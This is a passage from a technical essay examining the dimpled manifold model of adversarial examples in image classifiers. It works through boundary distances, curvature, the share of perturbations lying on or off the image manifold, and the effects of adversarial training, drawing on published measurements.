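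Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, proved an upper limit of this kind for random ReLU networks in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. They showed that the gradient stays large throughout a neighbourhood of the input, so following it downhill changes the sign of the output within a distance of about ‖x‖/√d, up to logarithmic factors.

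In *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks*, De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2020) proved that the boundary of a very wide random network is unlikely to be much closer than that. They also proved that along any one fixed direction, the label usually survives a move whose length is a constant fraction of ‖x‖. So even before training, the boundary is close in the worst direction but far away in a random one.

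Training does not change these distances much. In De Palma and colleagues' experiments, trained and random networks had very similar distances on MNIST, while on CIFAR-10 training reduced the distance by a factor of roughly three. Daniely and Schacham scaled each MNIST image to a length of 28 and trained networks to separate even from odd digits. At that length, the predicted scale of the distance for an untrained network is 1. For most images, they found adversarial perturbations with a length of a few units.

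For CIFAR-10, the result can be compared with measured distances. ‖x‖/√n is the root-mean-square of the input values, about 0.5 for a typical photograph on a scale from 0 to 1. A third of that is 0.17, which is within the range that Paiton and colleagues measured on their ordinary ResNet-50, where nearly all distances were below 0.25. The agreement is rough, since the theorems determine how the distance grows with dimension but not its exact size. Still, it suggests that random starting weights already account for most of the closeness.

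In high dimensions, clinging therefore can't mean that the boundary moves to the image manifold from far away. In measurements on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the boundary starts close to the images, moves further away, then gradually moves closer. *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* concludes that training creates the small distances, partly on the evidence that adversarial training keeps the boundary further away in the same architectures. But its curves also show images very close to the boundary at the start of training, so ordinary training may just fail to remove that initial closeness. Melamed and colleagues give a reason for this in a simplified setting, where the steep perpendicular slopes are left over from the initial weights.

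The boundary could still end up clinging to the image manifold. To test this beyond the individual adversarial directions they had found, Paiton and colleagues combined up to fifty of them into a subspace, sampled 100 random directions within it and searched for the boundary along each. The distance to the boundary grew smoothly as dimensions were added, but more slowly than the number of dimensions, so the boundary usually stays close between the original directions too. Their figures leave out directions in which the boundary point lay outside the permitted pixel range. For the ordinary network, at least 40% of the directions remained. The excluded points are probably further away on average, so the true distances may be somewhat larger.

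A boundary can be close to natural images without following the image manifold, though. The theorems about random networks hold for any fixed input, whether a photograph or static, so an untrained network's boundary is near almost every input. To show that training makes the boundary cling to natural images in particular, a study would have to compare its distance from those images with its distance from points far from the manifold, before and after training. The training curves can't settle this because both studies measured only images from the data sets. If the distances were similar everywhere, the boundary would still be close enough for attacks, but the image manifold would do little to explain why.

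### Why attacks transfer

Adversarial examples made for one network often fool another with a different structure or size. Shamir and colleagues call this the main remaining mystery and hope that the image manifold, which all the networks share, will help explain it.

A shared manifold would explain why each network has a boundary near the same image. But for an attack to transfer, the boundaries must also lie in similar directions from the image. Even with a sheet in a room, the cat side could be above one network's film and below another's. With 2,800 perpendicular directions, two directions chosen independently typically overlap by only about 2%, so a short step across one network's boundary would barely approach the other's. If random starting weights set the perpendicular slopes, separately initialised networks should have boundaries in unrelated directions. For attacks to transfer,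 the networks must learn some of the same directions from the data, and the dimpled manifold model doesn't explain how.

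## How sharply a dimpled boundary must bend

Shamir describes the dimples in his model as gentle, although Bell and colleagues name it as a model that depends on high curvature or sharp corners. In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) describe a boundary that stays close to the image manifold except for "shallow dimples that gently undulate" past the training examples. They argue that a steep perpendicular gradient lets the network bend the boundary "more gently", and that this makes training easier because the network does not have to bend the boundary sharply around each example. They also argue that adversarial perturbations of different images have similar lengths because the boundary lies just below any cluster of cat images and roughly parallel to it.

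They mention "sharper turns" only when discussing adversarial training, which they expect to deepen the dimples. Curvature and corners don't appear in the abstract of Shamir's MIT talk. For the disputed sentence, Bell and colleagues cite a third text, a "non-technical extended abstract" from 2021 with the same title as the talk. The June 2022 revision of the full paper does not call for sharp corners, whether or not that abstract did.

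### A row of cats and guacamoles

The wording doesn't settle whether the model needs sharp bends without its inventors having noticed. To find out, take a straight row of examples on a flat sheet, alternately guacamole and cat, with a distance L between neighbours. The film that represents the boundary has to pass a distance ε above each guacamole and ε below each cat. (With only two examples it wouldn't need to bend at all, because a flat film with a slight tilt could pass above one and below the other.) With a guacamole at x = 0 and a cat at x = L, a film of height

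b(x) = ε cos(πx/L)

does this. Its greatest slope is επ/L, halfway between neighbours. Its greatest curvature is επ²/L², directly above or below an example, where the film is level. The cosine is close to the gentlest possible shape. A film made of parabolic arcs would need a curvature of 8ε/L², about a fifth less.

For ε = 0.3 and L = 10, the radius of curvature is about 34, more than a hundred times the boundary distance, and the film tilts by at most about 5 degrees.

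Measured distances between images of different classes can replace the 10. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2024) reports that the closest two such images in the CIFAR-10 training set are 2.83 apart, and that the smallest distance between two classes is 5.06 when averaged over pairs of classes. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert, 2020) reports distances from 3.61 to 18.57 between each of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and the nearest image of another class. A depth of 0.3 is also realistic. When Shamir and colleagues restricted their attack on a CIFAR-10 network to off-manifold directions, the perturbations it needed had an average length of 0.305.

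| Depth ε | Spacing L | Greatest curvature | Radius | Greatest tilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.83 | 0.12 | 8.1 | 6° |
| 0.3 | 2.83 | 0.37 | 2.7 | 18° |
| 0.3 | 5.06 | 0.12 | 8.6 | 11° |
| 0.3 | 10 | 0.030 | 34 | 5° |
| 0.3 | 18.57 | 0.0086 | 116 | 3° |
| 1 | 10 | 0.10 | 10 | 17° |
| 3 | 10 | 0.30 | 3.4 | 43° |

Even if the whole row were as tightly packed as the two closest training images, a film at a depth of 0.3 would have a radius nine times its depth.

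Alternating the classes at every step is realistic for CIFAR-10, where images that are close in pixel distance often belong to different classes. When Park and colleagues classified each test image by copying the label of the nearest training image, they were right only 35% of the time.

### Closer boundaries are flatter

At a fixed spacing, the boundary's curvature is proportional to the depth of its dimples, so halving its distance from the examples also halves its curvature. In the dimpled manifold model, closer adversarial examples therefore go with a flatter boundary, the reverse of the common summary.

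This relation holds up to a depth of L/π, where the greatest tilt reaches 45 degrees. In a deeper wave, the boundary point nearest to an example lies on the wall between the example and its neighbour, where the film curves less, instead of straight above or below the example. For L = 10 the limit is a depth of about 3.2, ten times the distances measured on ordinary networks.

The perpendicular gradient sets the depth. Let y be the height above the sheet, and let the margin function for "cat" against "guacamole" be

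F(x, y) = gy − m cos(πx/L).

Here g is the slope of F perpendicular to the sheet and m is the margin by which the network gets each example right. F is zero at y = (m/g) cos(πx/L), so the depth is

ε = m/g,

as the first-order formula predicts, and the greatest curvature is mπ²/(gL²). With two classes, 90% confidence requires a margin of about 2.2. A slope of 7.3 per unit length provides it at a depth of 0.3. Make the slope ten times steeper, and the same confidence needs a depth of only 0.03. For L = 10, the radius then grows from 34 to about 340. With a slope of 0.73, the film has to be 3 units away and the radius shrinks to 3.4.

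On the sheet, y is zero and g drops out of the formula, so the network gives each natural image the same scores whether the boundary is 0.03 or 3 units away. This supports Shamir and colleagues on the geometry, but it weakens their argument that shallow dimples are easier to learn. In this example, the scores must vary just as much from one image to the next at any depth, so a gently bent boundary doesn't simplify the task on natural images. If steep perpendicular slopes do help, the advantage must come from how training changes the weights.

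The formula also covers the older picture that Shamir and colleagues reject. As g shrinks towards zero, the dimples deepen without limit, and the film becomes a series of walls that cut through the sheet at right angles, midway between neighbours.

### What could make sharp bends necessary

A flat sheet with evenly spaced examples favours gentle bending, but real data or networks could be less favourable in several ways.

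Curvature grows with 1/L², so a few very close pairs of examples from different classes could force sharp bends even if most examples were far apart. The radius becomes as small as the depth when L falls to πε, which is 0.94 for a depth of 0.3. The closest CIFAR-10 training images of different classes are three times that far apart. The margin is also wide in the maximum norm. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) gives 0.212 as the smallest distance between CIFAR-10 training images of different classes, nearly seven times the usual attack limit of 8/255.

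Other data sets have closer pairs. In a collection of German traffic signs, Risse and colleagues found two images of different classes only 0.90 apart. In CIFAR-100, Park and colleagues found a smallest distance of zero, so the same image occurs with two labels and no boundary can classify both copies correctly. A larger sample of CIFAR-10-like photographs would also contain closer pairs than CIFAR-10 does. But a few such pairs would explain sharp bends at only a few images. Sharp bends would be essential to the model only if a large share of images had a neighbour of another class within about three times their own distance to the boundary. Measuring both distances for the same images would show whether they do.

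A real image manifold also has many dimensions, so an example can have neighbours of the other class on all sides. This doesn't force the film to bend more sharply in any one direction. If all examples are at least L apart, each can have its own round dimple of diameter L, with the film at the height of the sheet everywhere else. The dimple's curvature can be kept to at most 16ε/L² in every direction, regardless of the number of neighbours or dimensions. For a depth ε of 0.3 and a spacing L of 2.83, this limit is 0.60, which is a radius of curvature of 1.7. The sum of the curvatures does grow with the number of dimensions, and this matters for random noise.

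The image manifold itself could also make the boundary bend, since a boundary that clings to a tightly curved manifold must curve with it. Shamir and colleagues expect the manifold to be "fairly benign", because compressing an image mostly means dropping fine detail and exploiting similarities between small patches. This gives some reason to expect gentle curvature, but it is not a measurement. If the manifold turned within a radius of about 0.3, the boundary would have to be sharply curved because of the clinging, not the dimples. One could check this by comparing the manifold's tangent directions at nearby images, though the autoencoders that researchers use to approximate the manifold may smooth out the very folds this check is meant to detect.

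The "sharp corners" reading is literally true of ReLU networks, whose boundaries consist of flat pieces joined at creases. The simplest such film is a zigzag, with a straight piece between each guacamole and the next cat and a crease directly above or below each example. If the depth is 0.3 and the examples are 10 apart, each piece tilts by 3.4 degrees and each crease turns by about 7 degrees. A crease would turn by 90 degrees only if the examples were 0.6 apart, which is twice the depth.

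The angle of a crease is a better guide than its curvature, which depends on the length over which it is measured. According to *The Geometry of Deep Networks*, shrinking the weights does not by itself change these angles. Adding up the angles along a path about as long as the distance from the input to the boundary would show whether the creases together make a sharp bend.

One could still object that the bending should be judged against the tiny boundary distance and not in absolute units. A radius of 3 is gentle for a boundary 0.1 away and tight for one 3 away. The natural measure is the curvature multiplied by the boundary distance, which for the cosine film is

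(επ² / L²) × ε = (επ/L)²,

the square of the greatest slope. It is 0.009 for a depth of 0.3 and a spacing of 10, and 0.11 for a spacing of 2.83. This makes the case for sharpness weaker, since halving the depth now reduces the bending to a quarter. Drawings of the model can give a different impression because they have to exaggerate the height for the dimples to be visible at all. If an illustrator stretches the height tenfold, a film that tilts by 5 degrees appears to tilt by 43.

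### Dimples and cones bend in opposite directions

Even a sharp dimple would not produce an adversarial cone, because its curvature has the wrong sign. A cat image sits above the bottom of its dimple, and the decision boundary rises around it like a bowl, which is positive curvature by the sign convention used here. An adversarial cone requires negative curvature, where the wrong-class region bulges towards the natural example.

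This difference changes the effect of random noise. An adversarial example that the network labels guacamole sits just below the bottom of the bowl. A sideways step along the sheet moves it under a higher part of the film, so it is further inside the guacamole region. The same step moves the cat towards the rising film. Dimples alone would therefore make adversarial examples more stable than natural ones at the same distance from the boundary. But Bell and colleagues found that stability dropped on the adversarial side in VGG16, so dimples can't explain that drop.

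Positive curvature can make a natural example vulnerable in additional directions. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018) illustrates the argument that if the boundary stays inside an arc that curves around the image, a long enough step in the direction of that arc must cross the boundary. In a dimple with a depth of 0.3 and a radius of 34, however, the step has to be about 4.5 long, fifteen times the shortest distance, so the additional directions don't give the attacker a shorter route.

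A decision boundary could have dimples even though measurements near natural images give a negative average curvature, because a dimple bends the boundary only in on-manifold directions, which are a small minority. Shamir and colleagues used 128 directions to approximate the manifold of CIFAR-10 planes and cars. At a curvature of 0.03 each, these contribute a total of about 4. The paraboloid that reproduces an adversarial cone needs a total of about 240 with the opposite sign, spread over 3,071 directions. A boundary could therefore curve around an image along the manifold and away from it in most other directions, and its average curvature would still be negative.

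Separating the two would require measuring curvature in the on-manifold directions alone, at the boundary point nearest to each image. Paiton and colleagues restrict their shape operator to subspaces spanned by adversarial or random directions, and the same method could use the tangent directions of an autoencoder's manifold instead. Small positive values, around 10ε/L², would fit the gentle dimples that Shamir and colleagues describe, and negative values would contradict them. Sharp dimples would produce positive curvatures close to the maximum possible at that point, which is one divided by the distance from the image to the boundary.

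## Whether adversarial changes leave the image manifold

Measuring on-manifold directions at a photograph requires an estimate of the image manifold. Shamir and colleagues made such an estimate to test their claim that adversarial perturbations are roughly perpendicular to the manifold. The perturbations they found make angles of 74 to 80 degrees with the estimated manifold, which is consistent with the claim, but random noise would make angles of 78 to 82 degrees with it. The angles alone are therefore weak evidence of what the networks have learned.

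Shamir and colleagues estimated the manifold with autoencoders. An autoencoder has an encoder, which compresses an image into a code of k numbers, and a decoder, which turns the code back into an image. As the code varies, the decoder's outputs trace out a k-dimensional surface. To find the directions of this surface near an image, they encoded the image, changed each number of the code slightly, one at a time, and recorded how the decoded image changed. The k resulting vectors span a flat patch, which they treated as the manifold around the image. The CIFAR-10 autoencoder covered only planes and cars, and the ImageNet one only goldfish and white sharks, so they attacked only images from those classes.

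### The two experiments

In the first experiment, they attacked each image with a Euclidean version of PGD and divided the perturbation's length by the length of its on-manifold part. They also added only the on-manifold part to the image and measured what share of the full change in scores it produced.

In the second experiment, they restricted the attack by projecting the gradient at each step either onto the flat patch or onto the directions perpendicular to it, and they stopped as soon as the label changed. The unconstrained lengths in this table follow from the percentages they report.

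| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input values, n | 784 | 3,072 | 150,528 |
| Manifold dimension, k | 16 | 128 | 3,584 |
| Perturbation length ÷ length of on-manifold part | 3.68 | 5.59 | 5.5 |
| Share of score change from on-manifold part | 8% | 4% | 2% |
| Mean length, unconstrained attack | 1.01 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Mean length, off-manifold attack | 1.05 | 0.305 | 0.152 |
| Mean length, on-manifold attack | 3.68 | 1.87 | 0.849 |
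| On-manifold length ÷ unconstrained length | 3.64 | 6.23 | 5.70 |

A perturbation that stays on the manifold must be about four to six times as long as an unrestricted one, whereas one perpendicular to the manifold can be almost as short. Shamir and colleagues conclude that the networks switch their classification mainly in response to off-manifold changes.

### What an unrelated surface would give

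Suppose the perturbation had nothing to do with the manifold. Rotate the coordinates so that the first k axes run along the flat patch. The squares of a random unit vector's n components average 1/n each, so the k on-manifold components together account for k/n of the squared length. The ratio of the full length to the on-manifold length is then about

√(n/k),

which is 7.0 for MNIST, 4.9 for CIFAR-10 and 6.5 for ImageNet. (Shamir and colleagues derive the same baseline and call it an upper bound on the average ratio. For k = 16 the average is in fact slightly higher, about 7.3, but this makes no difference here.)

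Adversarial perturbations lie farther from the manifold than random vectors do only on CIFAR-10. On MNIST and ImageNet, they lie closer. Shamir and colleagues explain the MNIST result by noting that even a linear classifier can do well on these digits, but they offer no such explanation for ImageNet.

The same baseline applies to the second experiment if the margin function F is nearly linear over the distances involved. Let g be the gradient of F at the image and g_on its on-manifold part. The shortest unconstrained perturbation points against g and has length F/‖g‖. Its on-manifold part is shorter by the factor ‖g_on‖/‖g‖. An attacker restricted to the manifold can make use only of g_on, and needs a length of F/‖g_on‖. The ratio in the first experiment and the ratio in the second are therefore the same number,

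R = ‖g‖/‖g_on‖.

R also determines the other two results. The on-manifold part of the perturbation should produce 1/R² of the score change, and the off-manifold attack should need to be 1/√(1 − 1/R²) times as long as the unconstrained one. The linear formula, with R taken from the first experiment, gives the following predictions, each followed by the measured value.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
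|---|---|---|---|
| On-manifold length ÷ unconstrained length | 3.68 / 3.64 | 5.59 / 6.23 | 5.5 / 5.70 |
| Off-manifold length ÷ unconstrained length | 1.04 / 1.03 | 1.02 / 1.01 | 1.02 / 1.02 |
| Share of score change from on-manifold part | 7.4% / 8% | 3.2% / 4% | 3.3% / 2% |

The two experiments agree so closely that they amount to a single measurement. The length of the on-manifold perturbations follows from the angle of the gradient, so it isn't separate evidence.

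The largest mismatch among the length ratios is the on-manifold one for CIFAR-10, and the step size may explain part of it. The on-manifold attack moved in steps of 1.2, compared with 0.12 for the unconstrained attack, and an attack that stops when the label changes can overshoot the decision boundary by up to a full step. If both attacks overshot by half a step on average, the true lengths would be about 1.27 and 0.24, and the ratio would be 5.3 instead of 6.2.

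### Attacks in random subspaces

Fawzi and colleagues proved that, when the boundary is nearly flat, an attacker confined to a random k-dimensional subspace of the n-dimensional input space also needs about √(n/k) times the usual distance. Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues tested this in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023), using networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They drew a new random subspace for each image, ran PGD inside it and recorded how often the attack succeeded at each limit on the size of the change.

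The attacker needed a larger budget in smaller subspaces, but the success curves all had the same shape. For Euclidean attacks, the curves nearly coincided once the budget was multiplied by √(k/n). An attacker with 128 of CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions should therefore need 4.9 times the usual budget to reach any given success rate. For maximum-norm attacks, the factor was k/n. Godfrey and colleagues derive both factors from a linear classifier and take the close fit as support for the view that adversarial examples come from locally linear behaviour in high-dimensional spaces.

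An on-manifold attack that needs a perturbation five or six times as long as an unconstrained attack does is about as difficult as an attack restricted to a random subspace of the same dimension. The results don't depend on the subspace having anything to do with natural images.

Godfrey and colleagues point out that a particular subspace can still differ from a random one. Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2022) prove in *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* that a random k-dimensional subspace very probably captures at least about √(k/n) of the gradient's length, and show that popular ways of choosing a subspace also capture a useful part of the gradient. An autoencoder's surface is not random either, so a result away from the baseline would be informative. For a random 128-dimensional subspace on CIFAR-10, the ratio typically varies by only about 0.3 around 4.9, so an average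 of 5.59 over many images is probably not due to chance, although the excess is small.

### Indifference is enough

Dividing the baseline by the measured ratio gives how steep F is in a typical on-manifold direction compared with a typical direction overall. The result is 1.9 for MNIST, 0.88 for CIFAR-10 and 1.2 for ImageNet. By this measure, the CIFAR-10 network is slightly less sensitive along the manifold than in a typical direction, and the other two are more sensitive.

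This does not refute the geometric claim of the dimpled manifold model. Nearly all of a typical adversarial perturbation is perpendicular to the estimated manifold, and the shortest path to the decision boundary leads off it. But the measurements don't support a preference for off-manifold directions, at least on MNIST and ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, off-manifold directions outnumber on-manifold ones 23 to 1, so they dominate the gradient even if each matters no more than an on-manifold direction.

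The boundary can be close even without a preference for off-manifold directions. If F has the same slope s in every direction, the nearest boundary point is F/(s√n) away, while an attacker restricted to the manifold must travel F/(s√k). The dimpled manifold model's claim that scores change steeply perpendicular to the manifold is then true of all the perpendicular directions combined, but not of any single one. Shamir and colleagues' account of training also assumes that networks learn to exploit the perpendicular directions, and a ratio near the baseline is no evidence of this.

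Their experiments with artificial images give clearer evidence of a preference. They generated the images from 128 variables by a linear, a trigonometric or a polynomial formula, so they knew the manifold exactly, and they took one PGD step from each of 100 samples. The average ratio was 32.8 for the trigonometric images and 18.1 for the polynomial ones, against a baseline of 4.9. On the trigonometric images, F was about a seventh as steep in a typical on-manifold direction as in a typical direction overall. With the linear formula the ratio was 1.0001, so those perturbations stayed almost entirely on the manifold.

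Adversarial changes to a trained network's inputs can therefore point strongly off the image manifold or stay mostly along it. Networks trained on natural images may show a weaker tendency either way than those trained on artificial images. But the manifold is known for the artificial images and only estimated for the natural ones, and an inaccurate estimate would hide a strong tendency.

### How well the autoencoders locate the manifold

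Shamir and colleagues report the average distance between an image and its reconstruction. It is larger than the adversarial distance on all three data sets.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean reconstruction distance | 2.1 | 7.88 | 38.8 |
| Mean unconstrained adversarial distance | 1.01 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Reported mean squared error | 0.00003 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Distance implied by that error | 0.15 | 0.55 | 3.9 |

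The distance from a typical image to the estimated surface is 26 times the adversarial distance on CIFAR-10 and 260 times on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10 the distance to the surface is 7.88, which is within the range that Risse and colleagues found for the distance to the nearest image of another class. A reconstruction can therefore be about as far from its original as a different picture is.

If the mean squared errors printed beside these distances are averages over input values on a scale from 0 to 1, the distances should be 10 to 14 times smaller, as in the last row. In that case, the printed errors and distances can't both be right. An extra division by the number of images in a batch would produce this kind of gap, but that is only a guess. Even the smaller distances exceed the adversarial distance on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

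The larger CIFAR-10 figure would make the autoencoder a poor approximation. The variance figures of Melamed and colleagues imply that a typical CIFAR-10 image lies only about 4.4 units from a flat 98-dimensional subspace. A curved 128-dimensional surface should be able to get closer than that, but the larger figure puts it nearly twice as far away.

The flat patch approximates the manifold near the reconstruction, so it may point in the wrong directions for an image that is far from its reconstruction. If the manifold curves with a radius of 20 units, its direction can turn by 23 degrees over a distance of 7.88. The on-manifold attack also moves along the flat patch instead of the curved manifold. On MNIST the attack needs to move 3.68 units, and over that distance the same curvature would take the manifold about 0.34 away from the patch, a third of the unconstrained adversarial distance.

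A small reconstruction distance wouldn't guarantee correct directions either, because it measures the estimate's position, while the experiments depend on its slope. For example, if the true manifold is a smooth sheet and the estimate has ripples one unit apart but stays within 0.1 of that sheet, the estimate can still tilt away from it by up to 32 degrees.

Such errors pull the measured ratio towards the baseline. If a network's true ratio is 32.8, as on the trigonometric images, tilting each of the 128 estimated directions by 30 degrees into a random perpendicular direction lowers the measured ratio to about 9, because each tilted direction picks up some of the steep perpendicular slope. A 10-degree tilt lowers it to about 21. The near-baseline results for natural images are therefore weak evidence either for or against a preference.

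Shamir and colleagues suspect a different error, that their autoencoders use more dimensions than the manifold has, which would make the true ratio larger than the measured one. But the autoencoders' surfaces may also leave out directions in which real images vary, such as fine texture that a code of 128 numbers can't store. The experiments would then count changes in that texture as off-manifold.

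The estimated directions do have some meaning, though. The on-manifold part of one perturbation darkened white strokes to open the loops of an 8, as one might to turn it into a 2. Another painted the grass under a plane blue, as one might to turn the plane into a ship. These parts had little effect on the scores. In the restricted attack on MNIST, the on-manifold perturbation added a circle to a 7 until it looked like a 9, even to people. When that happens, the network is right to change its label, so the result isn't an adversarial example and the size of the perturbation is a measure of the distance to a real 9.

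### A test with stronger generative models

*Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (Peng, Han and colleagues, 2025) makes the same kind of measurement with better image models. It studies attacks that reconstruct faces from a face classifier, and measures how much of the classifier's gradient points along the manifold of face images. Its alignment score, ‖g_on‖/‖g‖, is the inverse of Shamir's ratio.

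For 64 × 64 images, they took the manifold's directions from the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. The autoencoder encodes each image's 12,288 values as 256 numbers, so a random vector scores 0.144. The gradients of two ordinarily trained classifiers scored about 0.15 (VGG16) and 0.18 (FaceNet). In Shamir's terms, these are ratios of roughly 6.7 and 5.7, compared with 6.9 for a random vector.

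They also measured gradients at synthetic faces from two other generators, DCGAN and StyleGAN. A synthetic face lies exactly on its generator's surface, so no reconstruction distance distorts the directions. The scores were again only slightly above those of random vectors, and they stayed low as the classifier grew more confident about the face. The generator's surface may still differ from the manifold of real faces, but its errors would differ in kind from those of Shamir's autoencoders. Neither test suggests that ordinary networks avoid on-manifold directions.

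Peng and colleagues fine-tuned FaceNet with an extra reward for gradients that lie along the estimated manifold. The score rose from 0.175 to 0.406, which lowers the ratio from 5.7 to 2.5, while accuracy on test images fell from 96.5% to 91.8%. The gradients also came to look more like faces. These results show that the number of directions perpendicular to the manifold doesn't force a gradient to be nearly perpendicular to it. Comparing how far images lie from the decision boundary in these networks and in ordinary ones would show how much the closeness of adversarial examples depends on the gradient's angle to the manifold.

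### Strong attacks along the manifold

If classifiers are not especially insensitive to changes along the manifold, attacks along it should work too. Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, report that on-manifold attacks often work better than other attacks. Their first method runs PGD on the latent code of a generative model and decodes the result, so the altered image stays within the set of images the model can generate. The table gives the accuracy under this attack and under ordinary PGD with a maximum-norm limit.

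| Data and training | Ordinary PGD | PGD on the code |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 3.92% | 10.74% |
| MNIST, adversarial | 95.51% | 15.53% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 5.39% | 3.41% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 50.18% | 8.51% |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 0.00% | 0.26% |
| ImageNet, adversarial | 38.88% | 7.23% |

Against ordinary networks, the attack on the code is stronger only on CIFAR-10. Even there, the comparison doesn't contradict Shamir's distances, because Xiao and colleagues limited the change to the code, not to the pixels, and a small change to the code can be a large change to the image. The table does show that adversarial training against small pixel changes leaves many errors on the manifold. Training against the attack on the code also leaves many errors under small pixel changes. A CIFAR-10 network trained this way kept 26.66% accuracy under the attack on the code but only 3.21%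 under ordinary PGD.

Their second method allows a fairer test of the preference, since it limits the Euclidean length of the pixel change. They ranked the directions in image space by how much the training images of a class vary along them, and restricted the attacker to the first 500 or the last 500. Both groups have the same number of dimensions, so the baseline is the same for both. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 92.14% accuracy, the attack left 12% in the high-variance group and 22% in the low-variance group. Directions in which natural images vary most were therefore the more useful ones to the attacker. (For an adversarially trained network, their wording attaches the two accuracies to opposite groups from the ones their conclusion requires, so that comparison is unclear.)

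This suggests the opposite of Shamir's CIFAR-10 ratio, but 500 straight directions approximate the manifold much more crudely than a curved surface with 128 dimensions does. They include many directions that are off-manifold at any particular image. The 22% also means that an attacker confined to the last 500 directions, along which natural images hardly vary, could still fool the network on most images.

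An on-manifold adversarial example is a plausible natural image, so it could have appeared in the test set, where misclassifying it would count as an ordinary error. *A Manifold View of Adversarial Risk* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier experiments in which on-manifold perturbations accounted for part of the ordinary classification error. Xiao and colleagues mention work in which training on such examples improved accuracy on unaltered images. A network with perfect accuracy on natural images would have no on-manifold adversarial examples, but it could still have off-manifold ones.

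### Slanted perturbations

An attacker can combine moving along the manifold with moving straight off it. Zhang and colleagues prove that testing the two directions separately can miss almost every adversarial example. In their construction, the manifold is a line of length 1 in a plane, and every point on it belongs to the same class. The boundary is a distance of 1 from the line, except over short intervals where it comes much closer. With 100 such intervals and an attacker who can move by 0.3, the boundary comes within 0.15 of the line, and the intervals together cover only 1% of it.

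A move along the line never changes the label, and a perpendicular move changes it for only 1% of points. But every point is within about 0.01 of one of the intervals, so a slightly slanted move can change the label from every point. The wrong-class region extends towards the data in narrow spikes, and the nearest spike is a little to one side of almost every point.

Zhang and colleagues' construction offers a way to test the older idea that spikes bring the decision boundary close to natural images. If that idea were right, an attacker restricted to moves perpendicular to the manifold would usually have to travel much further than an unrestricted one. Shamir's off-manifold attack needed only 1% to 3% more distance, which counts against spikes that are narrow along the manifold, provided that the autoencoders get the manifold's directions roughly right.

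## Two predictions about training

If the decision boundary runs alongside the image manifold, changing the training images should move it in predictable ways. Shamir and colleagues use this idea to predict that adversarial training only deepens the dimples, and to explain geometrically how a network can learn to recognise cats in an experiment where every training image has the wrong label.

### Deeper dimples

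Suppose ordinary training has left the boundary a distance ε below an image of a cat. An attack moves the image down by 2ε, ε to reach the boundary and another ε to make the network confident of the wrong label. Adversarial training labels the shifted image "cat" as well. The sheet of images is now 2ε thick, and the boundary has to pass below the lower copy, about 2ε deeper than before.

Shamir and colleagues expect adversarial training to leave clinging much the same, because the shifted images are still very close to the manifold, but to make the dimples deeper. Deeper dimples take more pushes to form, which would explain why adversarial training is harder. The boundary also has to make "sharper turns" and may miss small clusters of images, which would explain the lower accuracy. To illustrate this, they train two small networks from the same random weights on points on a flat sheet in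 three dimensions, and the adversarially trained one ends up with deeper dimples.

Adversarial training moves the boundary away in large networks too. Paiton and colleagues measured a median boundary distance of slightly over 0.1 for the ordinary ResNet-50 and roughly 0.8 for the adversarially trained one. The argument predicts only about 0.3 (ε plus 2ε) for the second. In the argument, each image is shifted once, whereas adversarial training attacks the current network again at every step, so the boundary has to keep moving away.

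Any successful defence increases the distance to the boundary, so the prediction of sharper turns is more specific. In the cosine example, curvature is proportional to depth, so dimples eight times as deep should bend eight times as sharply. But Paiton and colleagues found that adversarial training flattened the boundary, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that it made the loss much less curved.

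These findings could both be right, because dimples bend the boundary only along the manifold. If images are 10 apart and the dimples are 0.8 deep, the dimples' curvature summed over all on-manifold directions is only about 10. The boundary could lose more curvature than that in the off-manifold directions.

It is harder to argue that the sharp turns lie between the examples, where measurements at the nearest boundary point would miss them. In the cosine example with a depth of 0.8, this happens only if images of different classes are less than 2.5 apart, which is closer than any such pair in the CIFAR-10 training set. Measuring the on-manifold curvature at the nearest boundary point before and after adversarial training would therefore be a fair test.

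There is some evidence that robust networks miss small clusters. Sanyal and Torr (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, found mislabelled images in MNIST and CIFAR. Ordinary networks fit nearly all their training images, including mislabelled ones, while adversarially trained networks fail to fit some of the mislabelled ones. A single mislabelled image is the smallest possible cluster. They also found that adversarial training produces more complex decision boundaries. This is compatible with the flattening, because a boundary can take a complicated route through the data while curving gently.

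### Perturbations that resemble the target class

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) found in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that robust networks learn representations that match human perception better than those of ordinary networks. An image changed a long way along a robust network's gradient starts to look like the target class.

Shamir and colleagues attribute this to deeper dimples. Adversarial training increases the off-manifold distance to the boundary but hardly changes the on-manifold distance, so a larger part of the gradient points along the manifold. Under the linear formula, the on-manifold share of the perturbation's length is the boundary distance divided by the on-manifold distance. For Shamir's ordinary CIFAR-10 network, this was 0.30/1.87, or 16%. If adversarial training raised the boundary distance to 0.8 and left the on-manifold distance unchanged, the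 share would be 43%, about twice the 20% expected of random noise. Repeating the autoencoder experiment on a robust network would test this.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) offers a different explanation. It defines a feature as any function f that assigns a number to an image, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. With labels y = ±1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive, and robustly useful if the average stays positive when an attacker may change each image within a set limit. A non-robust feature is useful but not robustly useful. Ordinary training rewards any useful feature, so networks also learn non-robust ones, which attackers exploit. Adversarial training discourages networks from using non-robust features.

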